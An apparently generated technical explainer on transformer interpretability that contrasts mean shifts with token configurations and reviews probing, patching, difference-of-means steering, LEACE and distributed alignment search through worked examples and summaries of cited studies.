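# Mean shifts and token configurations as carriers of information in transformers

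## What is a mean shift, and what is a configuration of tokens?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It revises these vectors in a series of layers and predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Any information the model has computed about the text, such as that a statement is false or that a name goes with a particular job, must be stored in these vectors. It can be stored as a mean shift, which is a shift that many of the vectors share, or as a configuration, which is how the vectors of several tokens differ from one another.

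The difference matters because the common tools suit only mean shifts. Steering, the usual way to change a model's behavior from the inside, adds a vector to the model's internal states while it runs. Most versions add the same vector at every token they modify, which moves those tokens together and leaves their arrangement at that layer unchanged.

A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for one token at one layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) stacks the hidden states of n tokens as the rows of an n × d matrix, where d is the number of values in each hidden state. Each layer adds to the values in this matrix in two steps. In the first step, attention, the model compares a token's hidden state with those of all tokens up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights. It then multiplies those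 hidden states by a learned matrix, sums the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the sum to the token's own hidden state. The second step, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

### Readable information and used information

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Researchers test whether a property is present by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from hidden states. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing something in the computation and watching the output. In patching, for example, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some hidden states from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer moves toward the first.

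Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer, whose tokens are image patches, after fine-tuning it to count objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the object patches' hidden states with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states did not change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but patching did change the prediction. Copying an object's hidden state from a two-object image into a one-object image, at a position that already contained the same object, changed the model's count from 1 to 2.

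In language models, the more familiar mismatch is information that is present but not used. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of the trials where the model gave a wrong one.

If deleting directions from a model has no effect, that shows the model can do without them at that point, not that it never uses them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers (two layers, one attention head each) to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by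 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Yet when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that attention compares, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes.

### Three averages

Papers in this area often use averages of hidden states, but they do not always make clear what they average over. There are at least three cases, and two of them share the name "centroid".

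The first is an average over examples, at one token position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took short true and false statements and recorded the hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends each one. They subtracted the mean state for false statements from the mean for true ones, which gives a difference-of-means vector, μ⁺ − μ⁻. Each statement contributes a single hidden state, so nothing is averaged over tokens. They chose this position after patching experiments showed that hidden states there affect whether the model classifies a statement as true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a more general reason for reading the final token, which is that attention runs only backward, so only the last position has gathered information from the whole input. The method can also be applied at other positions. *High-Dimensional Random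 Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines a separate difference of means for every layer and token position, and picks the final vector from among them.

The second average runs over tokens within one prompt. This is the centroid in the strict sense, and subtracting it leaves the configuration. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) makes this split for the YES and NO markers of a grid written out as text. The centroid is the mean of the markers' hidden states, and what remains is their "centered shape". *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) does the same with all the tokens of a prompt, then computes the covariance between every pair of tokens from the centered vectors. Adding the same vector to every token would not change these covariances, because the mean is subtracted first.

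The third is an average of final-token states over many inputs. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four language models 2,256 factual questions and, for each answer, such as "Argentina", averaged the final-token state over all the questions that received it. Rana calls this average an answer centroid. Subtracting one answer centroid from another gives a difference-of-means vector. An answer centroid is unrelated to the centroid of the tokens in a prompt.

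Rana's experiment also shows that readable information can become usable only late in the network. In each model, the nearest answer centroid abruptly starts to predict the model's answer well at one layer. One layer earlier, it already matched the answer for 28–35% of questions, against 6–8% when Rana shuffled the answers. Rana then moved the states of wrongly answered questions by the vector from the given answer's centroid to the right answer's. Before the abrupt improvement, this corrected 0–1% of the answers. At 90% of the network's depth it corrected 83–97%, compared with 2–4% for random moves of the same length. Rana suggests that the model overwrites an early move once the answer arrives at the last position, but did not test this.

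The word "shape" also causes confusion. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) contrasts the location of a class of texts with the shape of its distribution, meaning the spread of a cloud with one point per text. Two classes can have the same mean and different spreads, but we cannot infer from this how the tokens inside any one text are arranged.

Researchers often take two of these averages in succession. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) built vectors for character traits this way. They averaged over the tokens of each response, then averaged separately over responses with the trait and responses with its opposite, and took the difference. The first step is known as pooling, and most papers choose how to do it without comment. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models, with everything else fixed. The score was the chance that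 a probe ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. The best rule, one of the window-based ones, scored 0.780, and the common last-token rule scored 0.764. The gap is small in large part because several concepts were easy under every rule; on the moderately hard ones it was 0.042 to 0.113. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise reports that, for the language a text is in, averaging over tokens gives better results than reading the last one.

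Averaging over all tokens keeps the centroid but discards the configuration, and these scores do not measure that loss. If two prompts differ only in how their tokens are arranged around the same centroid, no classifier trained on the averages can distinguish them. Reading a single later token is less limited in this way, because attention may already have encoded the arrangement in that token's hidden state.

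### Splitting a change into two parts

Take two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers, a clean one and a corrupt one, and choose n tokens that correspond one to one. Subtract the corrupt hidden states from the clean ones, token by token, and stack the results as the rows d₁, …, dₙ of a matrix D. Let m be the average of the rows. Each row is then m plus a remainder:

dᵢ = m + rᵢ, where r₁ + … + rₙ = 0.

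The squared size of D, meaning the sum of the squares of all its entries, splits in the same way:

‖D‖² = n‖m‖² + (‖r₁‖² + … + ‖rₙ‖²).

This is because, when ‖m + rᵢ‖² is expanded and summed over the tokens, the cross terms add up to 2m · (r₁ + … + rₙ), which is zero because the remainders sum to zero. The vector m is the mean shift, which is the clean centroid minus the corrupt centroid. The remainder rᵢ is the change in token i's position relative to the centroid, and the remainders together make up the change in configuration.

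This split predates its use for comparing prompts. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) writes the matrix of hidden states itself as one row vector shared by all tokens plus a residual, with the shared vector chosen to be as close to the whole matrix as possible. If closeness is measured by the squared size of the residual, that vector is the average over tokens, as *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) explains. Applied to D, this means that no other single vector approximates the whole change better than m by that measure. For image models, *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) calls the token average the low-frequency part and the differences between tokens the high-frequency part.

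Dong and colleagues proved that in a network with only attention layers, and weights below a certain size, the residual shrinks toward zero doubly exponentially with depth, until all tokens have the same hidden state and no configuration is left. Transformers avoid this mainly because of their skip connections, which let each layer add to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

A two-by-two grid with a YES or NO marker in each cell, read from left to right and top to bottom, illustrates the split. In this example, the hidden state of a YES is (1, 0) and that of a NO is (0, 1). The pattern YES NO NO YES pairs the first row with the first column and the second row with the second column, while NO YES YES NO pairs the first row with the second column and the second row with the first.

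| Change | Rows of D | m | n‖m‖² | Squared size of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From NO YES YES NO to YES NO NO YES | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 |
| From NO NO NO NO to YES NO NO YES | (1, −1), (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, −1) | (½, −½) | 2 | 2 |
| Add v to all four markers | v, v, v, v | v | 4‖v‖² | 0 |
| Add v to one marker only | v, 0, 0, 0 | v/4 | ¼‖v‖² | ¾‖v‖² |

Crosswise and straight grids both contain two YESes and two NOs, so their centroids coincide at (½, ½) and the change is entirely in configuration. When the comparison is with four NOs, the number of YESes also changes, and the total of 4 divides equally between mean shift and configuration. In a real model, the centroids in the first line would rarely cancel exactly, because a marker's hidden state also depends on its position and on the text before it.

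The split between mean shift and configuration also depends on which tokens are in the set. If the set contains only the first and last markers of the crosswise grid, both change by (1, −1), which is a pure mean shift. The claim that a model stores something "in the configuration" is therefore incomplete without specifying the tokens.

To measure how much a change of prompt alters a model's activations, *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) divides the squared size of the difference by the squared size of the original activations. This ratio does not show how much of the change all rows share. Splitting the change into a mean shift and a remainder gives the size of each part, but not its effect. A small mean shift along a direction that later layers respond to may matter more than a large remainder along a direction they do not respond to.

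The last two lines of the table correspond to ways people steer models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition as computing the vector from differences at the last token, then adding it at every token position during generation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four places where researchers add such vectors: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token only, all output tokens, or all prompt and output tokens. Over the prompt tokens, only the first and last of these are pure mean shifts. Adding v to the final token alone mostly changes the configuration, and the shared part gets smaller as the prompt gets longer.

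Tokens can also move along the same direction by different amounts. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) contrast steering vectors with weight changes in image and video models. A steering vector s adds the same s to every token, while a change ΔW in a weight matrix adds ΔW zᵢ, which depends on the token's own input zᵢ. In the simplest case, where ΔW has rank one, every token moves along one fixed direction but by its own amount. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) similarly treats prompting as steering whose strength varies from token to token. If token i moves by cᵢv, the change has two parts, both along v: the mean shift, which is the average coefficient times v, and the remainder at token i, which is v times the difference between cᵢ and that average.

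### A configuration change as a set of shifts

Each row of D is the shift for one token, so a change of configuration is a set of shifts. Researchers can estimate each shift by averaging over prompts, as Marks and Tegmark did at one position. *SHIFT* (2026) does something similar in an image model. It estimates a "steering field", which has a separate vector for every token, from pairs of prompts with and without a concept.

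In the toy grid, suppose that many prompts all change from crosswise to straight. Averaging the change over prompts separately at each marker gives (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and adding each of these at its own marker turns the crosswise grid into the straight one. Averaging over the four markers as well gives a single shared vector, which is zero, so adding it at every marker changes nothing.

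Averaging over prompts works only if the tokens keep their roles. If half the prompts went from crosswise to straight and the other half from straight to crosswise, the average change at every marker would be zero. A mean shift whose sign varied from prompt to prompt would also vanish, so this weakness is not specific to configurations.

Suppose moving the centroid of some tokens doesn't change the model's answer, but restoring their configuration brings back the right one. This experiment compares using one shared vector with using a different vector for each token, but it doesn't test whether averaging matters. To test that, the experimenter would have to estimate each token's average shift from other prompts, apply all of these shifts to a new prompt, and measure how much of the effect remains.

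## When does a difference of means find information, and when does it steer?

Researchers can use a difference-of-means vector to steer a model, or to read a hidden state by measuring how far it lies along the vector. The same vector may work well for one use and badly for the other, and much of the research that followed the first successes is about why.

### Making the vector and adding it

Panickssery and colleagues (2023) turned the kind of subtraction behind Marks and Tegmark's (2023) truth vector into a general method for steering traits and behaviors, which they called contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied the method to dozens of traits, including a preference for immediate rewards.

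It starts from a question with two possible answers, such as whether the model would take $10 now or $100 after a week, labelled A and B. Braun made two copies of the question, one ending in the letter of the impatient answer and one ending in the letter of the patient answer. He ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on both and recorded the hidden state at the letter, after layer 13. Over N questions (250 in most of his experiments), the vector is

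s = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for the impatient and the patient copy of question i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their means. Which copy is paired with which makes no difference to s. The pairs are useful because both sets then contain the same questions, so that topic and wording cancel. The letter of the impatient answer has to vary between questions, or the vector would partly encode the letter.

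To steer the model, Braun gave it new questions without answers and added λs to the output of layer 13 at every generation step. The steering strength λ was usually 1.

Open-ended answers need a different contrast, because no single letter marks whether the trait is present. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had the model answer each prompt twice, once when told to show the trait and once when told to show its opposite. The experimenter must then choose which of the many hidden states to use.

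### What the means can hold

A linear classifier can only use information that appears as a difference between the class means. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that if all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor does better than one that makes the same prediction for every hidden state. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats this constant one on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the class means are equal.

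The first half of the proof assumes a convex loss (one whose graph curves upward). A linear predictor's average loss over a class is then at least its loss at the class mean, so replacing every case with its class mean cannot increase the average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes all cases identical, and the predictor cannot distinguish the classes.

XOR is the standard example of information that a difference of means misses. Each input is a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, and its class depends on whether the two numbers match. The matching pairs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, although multiplying the two numbers identifies the class every time. In the YES/NO grid, the equivalent question is whether the first two markers agree. Averaging over prompts loses the answer,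 even with a separate average for each marker. If a later layer computes whether they agree and stores the result along one direction, the means will differ along that direction.

The theorem applies to convex losses, not to accuracy. On the four XOR points, the rule "matching if the sum is above 1" gets three right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. If one class scores −1, −1 and 2 while the other always scores 0, both average 0, yet a random case from the first class outranks one from the second only a third of the time, compared with half by chance.

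Belrose and colleagues derived a tool from the theorem, also called LEACE. It edits hidden states so that the class means coincide, while changing the states as little as possible on average. It rescales the space so that the states spread equally in all directions, removes the directions in which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes it removes a single direction, or none if the means already coincide, as they do for the XOR points. So if a model's behavior doesn't change after LEACE, the model may still be using the class information in a nonlinear form.

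### Separation along the line

Even when the means differ, the classes may overlap. The discriminability index d′ measures how far apart they are along the steering vector. Project every hidden state onto the line through the two means, and call the resulting numbers P⁺ and P⁻ for the two classes. Then

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻))).

On a line scaled so that the means lie at −1 and +1, two bell-shaped classes with a standard deviation of 1 have a d′ of 2, and 16% of the negative cases lie above zero. Adding the full vector shifts every case by 2, which raises that share to 84%. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 0.5, and the same shift raises the share only from 40% to 60%.

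For reading, another direction may separate the classes better than the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. If both classes have the same spread, equal in all directions, w points the same way as the difference of means, which is then the best linear direction. Otherwise w gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose the means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Then d′ is 0.78 along the difference of means and 2.04 along w, which gives little weight to the first coordinate.

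A direction that is better for reading may be worse for steering. In this example, adding the difference of means moves the average negative case exactly to the positive mean. Moving that case along w until its score matches the positive mean's takes it to about (−0.9, 1.1), which hardly changes the first coordinate. If later layers use that coordinate, the model will not process the result as it would a typical positive case. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions affected the model's output more than the directions of other probes did.

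### How reliably the vectors steer

Braun tested steering on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's traits and preferences, with 500 new questions for each. He measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer (a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability). Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

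Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, as did datasets where the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. When Braun projected the hidden states onto directions found by linear discriminant analysis, the two groups separated completely even in the poorly steerable datasets. This is weak evidence of a clean representation, because he used the same 1,000 states to find the direction and to test it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size.

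A low d′ explains weak steering better than it explains steering that pushes the answer the wrong way. Adding s moves every hidden state in the same direction along the line. If the answer shifts in the opposite direction, later layers must be responding to something else, perhaps other content in the vector or the state's original position.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a final answer letter. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but they steered about equally well on average and largely succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Instructions and worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely but did not clearly improve steering. Agreement therefore helps predict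 which traits are steerable, but rewriting the prompts to increase it does not seem to make those traits more steerable.

The predictions have limits. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak as evidence that separability does not consistently track steering. It also argues that some of the variation is unpredictable in principle, because the difference between two hidden states adds up contributions from many overlapping concepts, and different mixtures can produce the same difference but respond differently to steering. Results also depend on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested other methods, including task vectors (single vectors meant to replace worked examples in a prompt), on up to 36 models and found large differences between models.

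A more modest use for d′ is choosing the layer. Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviors on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs per behavior. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best improvement on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, the median was 90–100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. The results were uneven. On Gemma-2-9B, the three-layer search matched the full search for impatience, raising the rate of impatient choices from 24% to 98%, but for hallucination it reached 76%, while the full search reached 96%. The geometry did not consistently predict which individual open-ended answers would respond to steering.

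### Does the vector point at an answer?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different predictor. A model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix. Billa applied this step to hidden states in earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the right answer scored highest. He then took the difference of means between prompts with one answer and prompts with another, and measured how much adding it raised the probability of the target answer.

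He did this for 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia, with similar prompts and about equal numbers of items on each side. On Gemma-2-2B, the best logit-lens accuracy in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from pairs where both the accuracy and the steering effect were close to zero. Among the 12 pairs with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52. On two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it stayed at 0.86 and 0.84 with the same accuracy cutoff.

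Parity, with the answers "even" and "odd", was an exception. Its best logit-lens accuracy was 0.265, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. When Billa applied the model's final step to the steering vector itself, the target word ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary. The vector was also short, with a length of 13.9 compared with 112.5 for the continents, so the class means nearly coincided. (Elsewhere Billa gives an accuracy of 0.02 for parity, which would make it an ordinary case of low accuracy and no steering.)

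Billa also trained ordinary probes on five broader kinds of task. The probes scored above 93% at every layer, although steering in the early layers had no effect. On sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe did best raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe scores may be less impressive than they look, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe's task was to pick these out, always answering "no" would have scored 98%.

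In another test, Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London toward Paris. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", but steering at the middle layer had no effect. Rana similarly found that moving between answer centroids works only late in the network. In both experiments, the vector may just promote a particular word, which needs a layer close to the output. Refusal is not tied to one word, and in Billa's tests steering it already worked from the middle layers of a small Llama model.

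### Errors that a probe can read but steering does not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a vector that separates right from wrong answers can also correct errors, using medical exam questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He studied what he calls "overthinking" errors, where the model reasons at length and gets a question wrong despite answering it correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

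A probe on the last token of a response distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the larger class would have scored 66.7%. The probe caught only 34% of the overthinking errors. Liu's abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the balanced figure is 62.3%. A second probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct responses better, at 81.5%.

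Liu then tried 29 settings of fixed steering, varying the vector, layer and strength, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering with vectors specific to each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Adding the direction that all the error types shared lowered it by 12.1 points. In three settings that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, mostly for the worse. As a control, Liu steered refusals, which worked, so the code was not at fault.

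Each test is weak on its own because it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. Liu argues that the 29 null results are decisive together, but many of them share the same questions and similar vectors, so they are far from independent. They still make a large benefit from this kind of steering unlikely.

A simpler reason to expect failure is that knowing an answer is wrong does not identify the right one. If the right answer is B on one question and D on the next, a single vector from "wrong" to "right" averages over these cases and need not favor either. Rana's successful corrections used a different vector for each pair of answers, and choosing the vector required knowing the right answer in advance.

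Removing the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu's abstract calls this method LEACE, but he only projected out the difference of means and did not test full LEACE. The drop suggests that the direction also carries something the model needs for answering. A small neural network trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so some internal correction may be possible.

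The readable signal was still useful for filtering out likely errors. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, then withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct. Accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### Which token to read from

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared different sources for the steering vector but always added it in the same way. They tried to make three models mention a given thing, adopt a style or persona, refuse requests, or answer with nonsense. The source text was a prompt with an instruction (for example, to use many emojis), the prompt plus an answer that followed it, or the answer alone. From each text they took either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. Another language model judged whether the steered output was readable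 and showed the target behavior.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These success rates are averages over models, behaviors and several ways of computing the vector, including the difference of means. Each was measured with the best layers and strength found in a search, so a user who had to fix these settings in advance should expect lower rates. The order also varied. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the prompt's last token.

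Ye and colleagues conclude that the best hidden states are those where the model is about to produce the behavior. This is the case at the end of a prompt, when the model has processed the instruction and is about to follow it, but not at the end of an answer, when it has finished. An average over prompt and answer includes many tokens at which the model is about to continue in the same style. To test this, they removed from such averaged vectors the component along a direction computed just before the behavior begins. Success on Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.521 to 0.305.

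They also found a better contrast, "tail subtraction", which takes the hidden state at the end of a full prompt and subtracts the state for the same final question and opening words of the answer, without the instruction or examples. The average of these differences is still a difference of means, but the two sides match more closely. On Gemma-2-9B, success rose from 0.601 with an ordinary set of negative examples to 0.863 with tail subtraction. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.348 to 0.546.

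Reading before the answer is not always better. Braun read some of his seven prompt types before the answer letter and others at the letter, and neither position clearly worked better. Choosing a letter is a much smaller task than sustaining a style, but the evidence is mixed for longer answers too. Ye and colleagues note that earlier work on a few persona traits reached a different conclusion from theirs.

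### Which tokens to steer

The vector does not have to be added to every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) decided at random, for each token, whether to add it. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering all of them. To keep over 75% of the effect when inducing fear or sadness, they needed to steer up to 70% of the tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model) both increased with the share of steered tokens.

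Their vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, so the percentages may not carry over to a difference of means. The arithmetic does. If a fraction p of the tokens moves by v and the rest don't move, the mean shift is pv, which accounts for a fraction p of the squared size of the change. With half the tokens steered, half of that squared size is in the configuration. But the model may not have used the configuration, because the tokens were chosen at random, and a text that has turned away from toxic language may continue that way without further steering.

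Steering more tokens may not make the effect more robust either. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyzes how shifting existing tokens can reproduce the effect of extra prompt tokens on attention output. Applying the same shift to more tokens can add conditions that must be met for the match to still hold when the input changes.

Random choice also ignores each token's state, as *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) points out. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two rules that use this state. Both leave a token alone if it is already on the desired side of a boundary along the steering direction. The first rule moves the other tokens to a fixed target, and the second reflects them across the boundary. With the boundary at 0 and the target at +1, a token at −3 moves to +1 under the first rule and to +3 under the second, while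 a token at +0.5 doesn't move under either.

Such rules move tokens by different amounts, so they also change the configuration. *Steer Like the LLM* reviews some recent methods that choose the amounts so that every token ends up equally far along the steering vector. This removes any differences between the tokens along that direction.

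## How do interventions on several tokens work, and what do they show?

To test whether a model uses a configuration, researchers have to give different tokens different values. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much they copy from the source (the prompt that supplies the new values). Experiments on tasks learned from examples, on binding and on the YES/NO grid all use these interventions.

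### From one shared vector to whole hidden states

Take n tokens whose hidden states have d values each, and let dᵢ again be the clean hidden state of token i minus the corrupt one.

| Intervention | Added at token i | Free numbers fixed in advance | Numbers copied from each source prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared vector | v | d | 0 |
| One averaged vector per token | vᵢ | nd | 0 |
| Patching k directions at each token | VVᵀdᵢ | k(d − k) | nk |
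| Patching whole hidden states | dᵢ | 0 | nd |

The columns of V are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If all tokens use the same subspace, specifying it takes k(d − k) numbers. With ten tokens, 4,096 dimensions and one direction, the shared vector has 4,096 free numbers and the averaged vectors have 40,960. The subspace patch has 4,095 free numbers and copies ten more from each source, one for each token. The full patch copies 40,960 numbers from each source.

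The numbers a patch copies contain information specific to the new prompt, and the more of them it copies, the harder it is to tell from its success which ones mattered. Numbers fixed in advance contain no such information, though they may overfit the prompts they came from.

### Patching a subspace

A subspace patch removes the current state's projection onto the subspace and inserts the source state's projection:

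h_new = h − VVᵀh + VVᵀh_source.

For a single direction v, this becomes h + (p_source − p)v, where p and p_source are the projections of h and the source state onto v. The part of h perpendicular to v doesn't change.

At token i, the subspace patch adds VVᵀdᵢ = VVᵀm + VVᵀrᵢ. It transfers the parts of the mean shift m and the change in configuration rᵢ that lie in the subspace. Because it transfers both together, a successful patch at many tokens is not by itself evidence for a configuration. Adding only VVᵀrᵢ would test the configuration alone.

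Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning the subspace. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses, including an intermediate variable. They run the algorithm on one input, replace the variable with its value from a second input, and record the answer. They make the corresponding swap in the network by rotating the hidden state, replacing k coordinates with those from the second input, and rotating back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two answers agree.

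An example from the same paper shows why the rotation is needed. A network computes "A and B" by rotating its two inputs by 20° and answering "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first hidden value for (0, 1) with the one for (1, 1) gives a sum of 1.54 and the answer "false", although changing the first input to 1 should make the answer "true". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate, and rotates again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

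Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%, with chance near 50%. These results are the best of three runs, scored on the training data.

The usual method searches one token's state. In a test on the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues used only the token from which the model makes its classification, because a rotation over all tokens was too large. BERT's hidden states have 768 values, so a rotation has about 295,000 free parameters for one token and about 118 million for the joined states of 20 tokens. DAS found what looked like a variable for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). A second rotation split this variable almost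 perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the state held the two words but not necessarily the relation between them.

Researchers can reduce the computation by fixing the number of directions at one. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) trains a single direction to raise the probability of the source's answer. Another version, Boundless DAS from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of directions.

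Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched for one direction in the joined states of 16 tokens. They gave GPT-2 sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other, whose name the model has to supply. The direction was meant to capture whether the repeated name came first or second. A single direction at the last token, after layer 8, reached 70% accuracy, while a single direction across the 16 earlier tokens, one layer before, reached 3%.

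Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the information is not distributed across tokens is too strong. The order of the names can reach the last token only through attention to earlier tokens, and the last token's own state at that layer gave only about 11%. The earlier tokens very probably still held the information, but not along one direction that works for all prompts. A patch along one joined direction copies a single number and moves the tokens in a fixed pattern, scaled by that number.

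### What success and failure imply

If adding the same vector to every token restores the clean answer, a mean shift is sufficient at that layer, although the model may not normally use one. If it doesn't, the information may lie in the configuration of the tokens, but the vector, layer or strength may also be wrong. If adding a separate vector to each token, averaged over prompts, then works, a fixed change in configuration is enough. If these averages also fail but a subspace patch succeeds, the needed values probably vary from prompt to prompt.

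Success with whole hidden states shows much less. The hidden states at a given layer together determine the model's answer, so patching every token there makes the rest of the run identical to the clean run, and recovery is 1 however the model computes its answer. Patching only some tokens can have the same result, because at the input layer the hidden states of two prompts differ only where their words differ, and replacing those states is the same as typing the other prompt.

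In later layers, the unpatched tokens keep the information they received in earlier layers. High recovery then shows that the patched tokens still held, in some form, the information that the rest of the model depends on. Low recovery can be more informative, because if the same patch worked in an earlier layer, the information has probably moved to other tokens.

### Controls for arrangement

Suppose a full patch at the four markers of the grid changes NO YES YES NO to YES NO NO YES and restores the clean answer. This may only show that the model reads those four tokens. Four controls help to establish whether their arrangement matters:

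- Add the mean shift m at all four markers. If this restores the answer, the configuration did not have to change.
- Insert the four clean states in a different order. This keeps the clean centroid and changes only which token has which state.
- Add the same four changes at other tokens, such as the words between the markers. An effect there would mean that the states do not have to be at the markers.
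- Replace the remainders rᵢ with random vectors that also sum to zero and have the same total squared size. This tests whether a disturbance of that size is enough.

If the arrangement matters, the correct patch should restore the answer and these four should not. A failure after reordering is weaker evidence than the others, because real hidden states also contain information about position and context, so the patch may fail only because the states are out of place. Reordering can also reproduce the original pattern, as four of the 24 possible orders of two YES states and two NO states do. A better version takes the states from a third prompt with two YESes in another arrangement and keeps each state at its own position.

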